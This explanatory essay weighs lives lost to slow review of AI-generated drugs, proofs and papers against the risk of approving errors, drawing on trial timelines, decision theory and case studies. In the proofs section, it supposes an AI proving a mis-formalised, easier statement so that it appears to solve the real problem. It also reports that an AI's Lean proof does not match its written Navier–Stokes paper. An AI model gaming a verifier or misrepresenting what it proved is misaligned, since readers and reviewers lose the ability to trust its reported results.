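# Weighing lives lost to slow review of AI-generated science against the risk of error

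## What has to be checked, and the three ways to lose lives

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce drug candidates, mathematical proofs and research papers faster than people can check them. When the result is a treatment, patients can die before the check is finished, but skipping it can also lead to deaths by letting false and harmful results reach patients. Statisticians and drug regulators have long argued over how to weigh these losses against each other, and most of their evidence comes from medicines designed without AI.

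The antibiotic synthecin is a recent case. *SyntheMol-RL* (Swanson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that designs molecules from purchasable parts. It searched 46 billion compounds for ones likely to dissolve in water and to stop the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing. The team synthesised 79 of the designs. Thirteen stopped the bacterium at a low concentration, and seven of those differed in structure from known antibiotics. The researchers mixed one of the seven, synthecin, into a cream and treated five mice whose wounds they had infected with MRSA, a drug-resistant strain to which epidemiologists attribute about 130,000 deaths in 2021. A day after infection, the treated wounds held roughly a hundred times fewer bacteria than those of five mice given the cream without the drug.

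A test in five mice leaves many questions unanswered. Treatment began one hour after infection, sooner than most patients see a doctor, and it held the bacteria near their starting level without clearing them. Nobody knows what dose people can tolerate, or whether synthecin works better than existing antibiotics. If the answers are good, patients could have it in about ten years.

AI generates many kinds of scientific output besides molecules, and each needs its own kind of verification, meaning any test of whether an output is true, effective or safe. A computer program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a mathematician needs only to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people care about. A research paper needs referees and, ideally, other researchers who repeat the work. A prediction, such as the shape of a protein, has to be compared with a measurement.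 A molecule needs a series of tests, the last of them in people. Synthecin began as a prediction, and 66 of the 79 designs fell short of the team's threshold for potency, although antibacterial activity was one of the two properties the model had optimised. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi argue that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

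An output can also pass every test and still be dangerous. If instructions for making a virus spread more easily were correct, verifying them would make them more useful to an attacker. Some AI developers therefore restrict access to models with strong abilities in biology, which is a separate decision from how long to test a result.

### From molecule to medicine

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The FDA's public guide *Step 3* describes the three phases of trials in people, which follow laboratory and animal work. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how much the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients, enough to reveal common side effects and first signs of benefit but too few to establish whether the drug works. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000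 patients to establish whether it does. The company then files an application, which the FDA reviews.

Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, estimated how long each stage takes on average. Companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished, so the phases overlap. The last column of the table adjusts for this by applying Sertkaya and Berger's Phase 1 method to the two later phases as well.

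| Stage | Average patients per trial | Average length (months) | Months until the next stage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | – | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 27.8 | 16.6 |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 34.0 | 27.2 |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 38.0 | 25.9 |
| FDA review | – | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The last column adds up to 117 months, just under ten years. Phases 2 and 3, the trials that test effectiveness, take 53 of those months. That is more than 60 per cent of the time between the first human dose and approval.

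Even the 16 months for review overstate the FDA's share, since they include the time companies spend answering its questions. Under its agreement with the industry, the FDA aims to decide on a novel drug within ten months, or six if the drug has priority, after a 60-day check that the application is complete. For applications from fiscal 2024, it made 38 of 40 priority decisions and 27 of 29 standard ones on time, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. The median time from submission to approval in 2024 was 11.7 months, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Review takes much longer when the FDA does not approve a drug in the first round. By the agency's preliminary count, 76 per cent of priority applications and 68 per cent of standard ones from fiscal 2024 won first-round approval. For earlier drugs that needed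 more than one round, Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, estimated that failing the first round added 829 days to the review.

Other datasets divide the time similarly. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, followed 340 drugs approved between 2015 and 2022. Drugs that went through none of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development took a median of 7.2 years from the request to begin human testing to the application, and 8.3 years from the request to approval. For drugs in at least one such programme, the figures were 6.0 and 7.0. Review accounts for about one year in seven or eight. The total is less certain. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median for clinical development alone at 10 years in 2025, and attributes this to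 slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between them. The magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports 8.9 years for 2024 from the same series, so the figure varies considerably from year to year. On IQVIA's number, synthecin would need more than a decade, because its laboratory work is unfinished. All these durations are for drugs that succeed, and Sertkaya and Berger put the chance of getting from laboratory work to the market at 8.5 per cent.

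So far, AI has sped up the laboratory stage, the first row of the table, more than any other. Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at Novartis, suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI could eventually cut five years from discovery, but that no algorithm can bypass safety trials in people. Marshall must be counting from an earlier starting point than Sertkaya and Berger, who put the whole laboratory stage at under three years. If AI eliminated that stage, 86 of the 117 months would remain.

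The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that better drugs can make trials more likely to succeed without making them faster. She says Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, confuses the two when he speculates that trials could take a year once AI designs the drugs. Her test case is osteoporosis. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of the disease, and 84 per cent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, against 58 per cent across all diseases. The trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures to show a difference between the two groups.

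Some drugs do reach approval quickly. Brown and colleagues found that elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, went from the start of clinical development to approval in 1,043 days, while the company's earlier drugs for the disease had each taken more than 2,000. They credit experience and a clearer understanding of what the regulator wanted. AI could perhaps help repeat this time saving, though it came more from knowing how to run the trial than from the molecule.

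### Why companies must show that a drug works

The requirement to prove effectiveness dates from 1962. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad were giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. Kelsey found the evidence of safety too thin and refused to clear the drug. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked it to thousands of babies born with missing or shortened limbs, most of them in Europe. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which President Kennedy signed in October 1962. Companies had previously needed to show only that a drug was safe, but the amendments also required them to show that it had the effects claimed on its label.

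The thalidomide scandal led to a requirement that drugs be tested for effectiveness, even though thalidomide did work as a sedative. It was also harmful, and the old law had already given Kelsey grounds to stop it for that reason. The case for testing effectiveness therefore has to rest on other evidence. The best came later, when the FDA reviewed drugs that companies had put on sale before 1962. By 1984 it had covered 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. Doctors had prescribed these for years without noticing. Patients on an ineffective drug suffer its side effects without benefit and may go without one that works. Judging whether a drug is safe enough also requires knowing its benefit. Oncologists, for example, accept toxic treatments because the benefit outweighs the harm.

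Effectiveness trials also supply most of what regulators know about harm. Suppose a drug seriously injures one patient in 500, and half the volunteers in each trial receive it. With the average numbers of trials and patients that Sertkaya and Berger report, the Phase 2 trials would have about a 30 per cent chance of including at least one such injury, and the Phase 3 trials about an 80 per cent chance. A regulator that waived Phase 3 because the drug seemed certain to work would lose that 80 per cent chance of seeing the injury.

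Not every trial is worth the time it takes. Epstein and Niazi point to biosimilars, near copies of existing biological medicines, for which laboratory comparison can sometimes answer all the questions a further trial of effectiveness would be run to answer. They want regulators to name the uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, and to accept other evidence that resolves it. A first drug against an unproven target, such as a new mechanism in Alzheimer's disease, would still need the full trial.

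### Two errors and a delay

Suppose synthecin's makers have finished their trials and the FDA has to decide whether to approve the cream. The agency makes a Type I error if it approves the cream when it doesn't work or does more harm than good. Patients then use it in place of an antibiotic that would have cured them, and some of their infections spread to the blood. The agency makes a Type II error if it rejects the cream when it works. Every patient the cream would have saved then goes without it for as long as the refusal stands.

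Now suppose the cream works and the agency approves it, but two years later than it could have. The agency has made neither type of error, but people whom synthecin would have saved died in those two years. Their loss is the delay cost, which is the health lost before something that works gets a favourable decision.

Suppose, using invented figures, that synthecin would prevent 1,000 more deaths a year than existing antibiotics do, until a better drug replaces it in twenty years. Refusing it permanently would lose 20,000 lives, and delaying it by two years would lose 2,000. If the cream is useless and causes 300 extra deaths a year by displacing better treatment, and doctors take four years to notice, approving it would lose 1,200. Other figures could reverse the ranking. The harm from delay also depends on the disease, because a patient with a fast infection cannot wait two years for a drug,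 while one with a slow illness may still get some of the benefit late.

Critics of the FDA often count delay as part of the Type II error. In his essay *The Invisible Graveyard*, for example, Tom Pandolfi counts as Type II errors the useful drugs that the agency has not approved "due to delays or bans". Combining the two may do no harm in a tally of deaths, but it does when deciding what to change, because the two losses have different remedies. An agency that asks for stronger results from a trial of fixed size will approve fewer useless drugs but refuse more good ones. If it asks for a larger or longer trial instead, it can reduce both errors, but patients wait longer. A delay also affects every good drug, including those the agency would never have refused.

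Pandolfi also mistakes the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes to reach the market for the time regulators need to approve it. Most of that time goes to research and trials. The complaint is still partly right, because the FDA decides what the trials have to show, which affects how long they last. But hiring more reviewers could shorten only the 16 months at the end of the table. To shorten the 53 months of Phases 2 and 3, companies would have to run trials more efficiently, or regulators would have to accept smaller trials or quicker measurements.

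Counting deaths alone is a crude way to compare these losses. Saving a 30-year-old who has fifty years left gains ten times as much life as saving an 85-year-old who has five. Health economists therefore often count life-years, where one life-year is one year of life for one person.

Life-years in turn leave out harm that does not kill, such as the injuries of the many thalidomide children who lived to old age. The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) includes that harm. The DALYs that a disease or a drug causes equal the years of life lost to early death plus the years people live with a disability, with each year of disability multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (a state as bad as death). With an illustrative weight of 0.2, a person who lives sixty years with a damaged limb accounts for 12 DALYs, the same number as someone who dies twelve years early.

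## How AI-generated results have fared when checked

Checking an AI-generated proof can take a day, while checking an AI-designed drug takes about a decade. Research papers fall in between. AI has the best record where checking is fastest, partly because quick checks let developers discard failures before anyone else sees them. A drug company often learns that a molecule has failed only after giving it to patients.

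### Proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody could have read it all, but a day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

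The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled all of the code on their machines, and Lean reported no errors. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several independent proof checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of them needed only 28 minutes.

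The communities used several checkers because Lean is a program and can have bugs. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 someone exploited a flaw in Lean's core to publish a false proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Two of the checkers that examined the Riemann proof come with a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

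No proof checker can verify that the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line translation into Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. An error that made the statement easier to prove than intended would be worse, because an AI could prove it and appear to have solved the original problem.

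Longer statements are harder to inspect. When the AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages, it needed about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

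OpenAI's October 2026 release is harder to judge than the Riemann proof. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

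Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 per cent) were withdrawn, but that counts only errors found within a day. None of the three came with Lean code. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts did, but a reader still has to check what the code proves. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena counted around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. In mid-November nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of the other papers, though Xena's author saw no reason to expect them to fail.

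A correct formal proof may not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. An AI can change the argument while turning it into code that Lean will accept. The theorem stands because Lean checked a proof of it, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the written paper can't rely on that check. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of ambiguous mathematical prose.

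Some mathematicians object to the flood of proofs even if every one is correct. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that people have too little attention for hundreds of manuscripts at once. It calls OpenAI's release "industrial pollution". Understanding can lag far behind certainty, as it does with the Riemann proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but its draft of 22 November still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful about AI but warns that formalising everything in haste would probably do lasting damage.

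Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics mainly for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true but can wait to understand it. On that view, once a machine has checked a proof, slow review does little further harm. The shortage of reviewers' attention matters more in fields without a tool like Lean, where people have to find the errors.

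### Papers and expert review

Human checkers sometimes reject correct results by mistake, a Type II error. As AI gets better than the people who check it, a disagreement between them and the AI becomes weaker evidence that the AI is wrong.

A research paper is slow to check because the reviewer has to work out what each claim depends on. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that science used to be partly protected because a plausible paper took months to produce, which deterred people with nothing to report. AI has removed much of that effort, but every reader verifying a paper still has to reconstruct its argument. Reviewers are already handing some of this work to AI. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews for a major AI conference.

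Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem. In the tests Ma cites, automated checkers missed too many significant errors in scientific manuscripts to be useful as filters. Careless authors can also keep using unreliable models even if the best ones improve. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map of its claims, evidence and assumptions that a reviewer can check piece by piece. Making one takes extra work and expert judgement, so authors would need an incentive.

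Researchers at Stanford have had more success using AI as a checker in mathematics. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system for experts who face many AI-generated solutions, most of them wrong. OSVerify splits each solution into parts and asks a model to suggest errors in each part and in the whole. A model then examines each suggested error separately and decides whether it is real and whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects a solution if at least one error passes both tests, and the expert reads the remaining solutions.

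Nie and colleagues judge such a filter by how many solutions the expert has to read for each correct one that gets through:

reviews per correct solution = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f))

Here p is the share of all solutions that are correct, t is the share of wrong solutions that the filter rejects, and f is the share of correct solutions that it rejects (its Type II error rate). The researchers first set a limit on f, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and valuable, and then try to make t as large as possible.

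If one solution in twenty is correct, an expert without a filter reads 20 solutions to find a correct one. One way to filter them is to ask a model for 16 verdicts on each whole solution and count the votes. On a set of research-level problems, with wrongful rejections limited to 5 per cent of correct solutions, voting rejected 36 per cent of the wrong ones, so the expert would read about 14. OSVerify rejected 58 per cent, which would cut the number to about 9. Averaged over three sets of problems, with the same model and the same 5 per cent limit, OSVerify left experts 46 per cent fewer wrong solutions than voting did, and 57 per cent fewer after Nie and colleagues trained the part that judges errors.

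The share of wrong solutions the system can reject depends heavily on how many correct ones it is allowed to lose. On problems from the Putnam competition for university students, the untrained system with one of the models rejected 70 per cent of wrong solutions when it could lose 5 per cent of the correct ones, but none when it could lose no correct ones. The researchers chose the rejection cut-off on the same problems they used to report the results, so a laboratory that fixes its cut-off in advance should expect somewhat worse results. On the other hand, they deliberately used weak models.

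Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions survived once the mistakes were corrected. These preprints are a better guide to unformalised AI proofs than the three withdrawals, but the sample is small. With no fatal errors in 11 papers, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as one in four. In a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, OSVerify also caught a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of review by other AI models had missed.

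Mathematics is a favourable case for AI checkers because everything needed to find an error is in the written proof. A biology paper can be consistent and still report a result that came from contaminated cells. Somebody has to repeat the experiment to find out, and laboratories can't do that as fast as AI can suggest experiments. How well they choose what to test first will therefore affect how quickly a useful idea reaches patients.

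### Drugs

For several years the most hopeful figures about AI-designed drugs came from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They found that 21 of the 24 such drugs that had completed Phase 1 had succeeded, a rate of between 80 and 90 per cent, which was well above the historical average. Four of the ten that had completed Phase 2 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

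Both samples were small, so the true rate behind 21 successes in 24 could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97 per cent, and the rate behind four successes in ten anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Still, we would expect this pattern if AI were better at designing molecules than at understanding disease, because success in Phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, and success in Phase 2 mostly on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients.

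If these rates held, and AI-designed drugs then succeeded in Phase 3 as often as other drugs do, about 20 per cent would get through all three phases. Teslo puts the usual rate for drugs entering trials at about 10 per cent. Doubling it would be a large gain, but four out of five AI-designed drugs would still fail, and a regulator that skipped the trials could not tell which ones.

The number of AI-enabled drug candidates is growing gradually. Researchers identified 129 at 69 companies in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). Most are at an early stage. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report on a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The review found that AI-derived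 drugs face the same obstacle in Phase 2 as conventional ones.

No AI-discovered drug has FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last updated on 18 November. The table shows three of the tracker's most advanced candidates.

| Drug | Disease | Stage | What AI contributed | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds for a known target | FDA decision in early 2027 |
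| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 3 | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Main results in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3 | Improved an antibody | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Rentosertib is the best test of whether AI can discover a medicine from start to finish. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. About half of patients die within three to five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick out the protein TNIK as a target and to design the drug that blocks it. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a Phase 2a trial that randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Side effects,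 the trial's main measure, were about as common on the drug as on the placebo.

The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98 millilitres among the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo. A difference of 119 millilitres in three months would be impressive in a disease that usually only gets worse. But the margin of error, roughly calculated from the published confidence intervals, is about 130 millilitres either way, so the result is consistent with the drug having no effect.

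Insilico's Phase 3 trial of rentosertib began dosing in September 2026. The company plans to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with placebo over a year. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well, although the trial registry lists the main results as due more than three years after the start. Many people who have the disease today will die before then. If rentosertib works, some of those deaths will be due to the delay. If it doesn't, the trial will have spared later patients a useless drug whose side effects include liver damage.

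Other AI-discovered drugs have looked promising early and then failed. Recursion used AI to find a new use for the compound REC-994, treating a disease that causes abnormal blood vessels in the brain. After a year of treatment, scans suggested that the highest dose was shrinking patients' lesions, but longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 was safe in a Phase 2a trial in 2023 but did not relieve itching or inflammation. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives another example, Verge Genomics' drug VRG50635 for the nerve disease ALS, which got no further than an early trial.

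Zasocitinib has much stronger results. In the two late-stage trials on which approval mainly depends, 69 to 71 per cent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. The FDA has given the application priority and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. Approval would probably produce headlines about the first AI drug. But Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call a molecule found in 2020 the first approved AI drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

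The success rate of AI-discovered drugs depends on which drugs are counted. If the category includes every drug whose makers used some machine learning, it will soon cover nearly all new drugs, and its success rate will approach that of drugs in general. Under a narrower definition, only a handful of drugs qualify. Zasocitinib acts on a protein that researchers already knew was involved in the disease, so its success is little evidence of whether AI can find new targets.

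### How much testing a model can replace

Drug companies report that AI is already saving them time before trials begin. Novo Nordisk says it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. If the rounds follow one another, that cuts the total from 64 weeks to about 12. Novartis says the average time from starting a project to having a drug candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years.

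People disagree about whether AI will get drugs through trials and approval faster. Dario Amodei, who had speculated that trials might take one year, was more cautious when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. He said trials and experiments would still take time, but AI could speed them up substantially. He also spoke of his father, who died of a disease shortly before researchers found a cure, and hoped that "fewer families miss a cure by a few years", according to Ya Libnan. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who worked on the count of 129 candidates, expects many more AI drugs to enter trials but doubts they will win approval faster.

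Teslo's osteoporosis example shows that a high success rate does not make trials short. Teslo also questions whether AI can reach near-certainty about a drug without more trials. Large late trials mostly confirm whether a drug works, but researchers also learn from small early trials how it behaves in the body. Most models are trained on data from cells and animals, which are an imperfect guide to people. To predict what a drug will do in patients, they need patient data from trials, so Teslo wants early trials to start sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

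Slow trials also influence which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. For blood cancers, the FDA nearly always accepts a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for an outcome patients feel, such as survival. For solid tumours it does so only about half the time. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research spending. The two groups differ in other ways too, so trial length may not explain the whole gap. But if it explains even part of it, counting only the patients who wait for an existing drug understates the harm from delay, because it misses those whose drug no company tried to make.

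Amodei could instead answer Teslo by arguing that stronger drugs need smaller trials. The number of patients needed to show that a drug works falls roughly with the square of its effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Zasocitinib's effect is so large that fewer than 20 patients in each group would probably have been enough to detect it. Teslo's osteoporosis trials show what happens when drugs succeed often, not what would happen if their effects were much larger.

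Even so, a strong effect does not make rare harms easier to see. To have an 80 per cent chance of observing an injury that affects one patient in 500, a company has to give the drug to about 800 people, however well it works. A trial of 40 patients would probably miss that injury, leaving doctors to discover it after approval. Harms that develop slowly also take as long to appear with a powerful drug as with a weak one. Better drugs could therefore shorten tests of benefit, but safety testing would still set a minimum size and length for trials.

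In an essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Epstein and Niazi propose that regulators name the uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, which offers a way to decide which requirements to keep. Under their proposal, validated models, laboratory analysis, records from ordinary care and smaller trials could replace a traditional trial. The FDA would insist on a randomised trial where nothing else could resolve the uncertainty.

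Their two cases, biosimilars and a first drug against a new Alzheimer's target, differ in what regulators already know. The medicine that a biosimilar copies has already helped patients, so the open question is whether the copy is close enough. With the Alzheimer's drug, nobody knows whether acting on the target helps at all, and a model can't answer that from existing data because no one has yet collected the data needed. AI had a role in both zasocitinib and rentosertib, but zasocitinib is closer to the biosimilar case because researchers had already learned more about its target from earlier drugs.

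Sanofi's asthma treatment lunsekimig falls between these cases. The company says it saved at least a year by using an AI-enabled approach to turn early biological findings into clinical decisions, which let it skip a dose-selection study. That trade-off could be reasonable under Epstein and Niazi's principle, since later trials will still show whether patients benefit. But if the dose is wrong, a good drug could fail, a Type II error that would also waste the years spent on those trials.

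Epstein and Niazi also propose conditions for models that replace other evidence. They say companies should test these models against real patients' outcomes, not only against other models. Reviewers should be able to see the training data, the assumptions and the ways a model fails, and monitoring should continue after approval. Testing against patient outcomes is the hardest condition to meet, because a truly new kind of drug may have no earlier outcomes to compare with.

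The FDA has adopted a similar principle for AI models, though not for evidence in general. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. A company first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then rates the risk by how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. It plans tests in proportion to that risk, runs them, documents the results and judges whether the model is good enough for the purpose. If it isn't, the company can bring in other evidence, improve the model or give it a smaller role.

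One example in the guidance is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients who can go home. The model alone would make that decision and a mistake could kill someone, so the company would have to produce strong evidence that the model works. The same model would need less testing if doctors also examined each patient before discharge.

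The guidance does not cover AI that companies use only to discover drugs. The FDA judges an AI-designed molecule by the same trials as any other, so synthecin, the experimental antibiotic, would get no advantage from having been found by a model. Epstein and Niazi would have the agency justify its existing requirements, but the guidance does not call for this. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that several officials who led the agency's work on AI have left, so it is uncertain how quickly the FDA will develop its approach.

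## Decision theory: how strict should the test of one candidate be?

When a drug's last trial ends, the regulator has to decide whether patients who took the drug did sufficiently better than patients who did not. Luck can make a useless drug look good or hide the benefit of a good one. The usual rule limits the Type I rate, the chance that a useless drug passes, to 2.5 per cent. Companies then recruit enough patients to give a drug that works an 80 or 90 per cent chance of passing. The limit is normally the same for a fatal cancer drug as for a hay fever drug.

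In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) argue against using the conventional error rates in drug trials. Trial designers took these rates from industries such as manufacturing, where a wrong rejection means the maker loses a good product. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead use Bayesian decision analysis to choose the trial's size and the threshold for approval together, minimising the expected harm to patients.

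### The expected cost of a trial

Their trial has two equal groups, one taking the new drug and the other a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works, with an effect of known size, or does nothing except cause side effects. The expected harm from the trial and the decision that follows is:

expected cost = p₀·c₁·(N·α + n) + p₁·c₂·N·(β + γ·n)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for pancreatic cancer |
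|---|---|---|
| p₁ and p₀ | Chance that the drug works, and that it does not | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| c₁ | Harm to each patient who takes a useless drug | 0.07 |
| c₂ | Harm to each patient who goes without a drug that works | 0.71 |
| N | Patients affected by the decision | 22,670 |
| n | Patients in each group of the trial | 1,027 |
| α | Type I rate: chance that a useless drug passes | 27.9% |
| β | Type II rate: chance that a drug that works fails | 1.2% |
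| γ | Share of a good drug's benefit lost for each patient added per group | 0.00004 |

If the drug is useless, n patients take it during the trial, and all N take it afterwards if it passes. If the drug works, all N patients go without it when it fails the trial, and even when it passes, they lose some of the benefit by waiting for the result. The term γ·n represents this loss, which grows with n because each extra patient makes the trial a little longer. With 1,027 patients per group, the loss is 4 per cent of the drug's total benefit. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose γ without deriving it from data.

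The two harm figures use the same scale from 0 to 1 as the weights in a DALY. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate c₂ by adding the deaths from a disease in the United States in 2010 to the years of disability it caused, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They calculate c₁ in the same way from the adverse effects of medical treatment, and use the result for every drug.

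They then find the trial with the lowest expected cost for each of 25 leading causes of death. Five of them show the range.

| Disease | Harm of going without (c₂) | Patients per group | Best Type I rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
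| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

On these figures the usual 2.5 per cent is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. It would be the best choice only for a much milder condition, with a harm figure of 0.02 to 0.04 and no more than about 25,000 patients. The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar results, with ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

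### One drug for pancreatic cancer

The pancreatic result is easy to reproduce. Dividing the measured difference between the groups by its standard error gives the trial's score. If the drug is useless, the score varies around 0. If the drug works, it varies around

d = (effect / σ) × √(n/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of patients' results. The score has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume an effect of σ/8, so with 1,027 patients per group d is about 2.83.

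The drug passes if its score reaches a critical value. Lowering that value lets through more useless drugs and more good ones. The regulator should keep lowering it until the harm from the extra useless drugs equals the benefit from the extra good ones, which happens at

critical value = d/2 + ln(p₀·c₁ / (p₁·c₂)) / d

If the drug has an even chance of working and the two harms are equal, the logarithm is zero and the critical value is 1.42, halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, going without a good drug is ten times as harmful as taking a useless one. The logarithm of 0.07/0.71 is −2.32, which lowers the critical value by 0.82, to 0.60. A useless drug scores at least that much in 27.5 per cent of trials. (Montazerhodjat and Lo's 27.9 per cent comes from unrounded inputs.)

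The usual rule sets the critical value at 1.96, so 19 per cent of drugs that work would fail a trial of this size. The expected loss is equivalent to about 1,930 patients losing their health completely under the usual rule, and 690 with the lower critical value. Delay accounts for nearly half of the 690.

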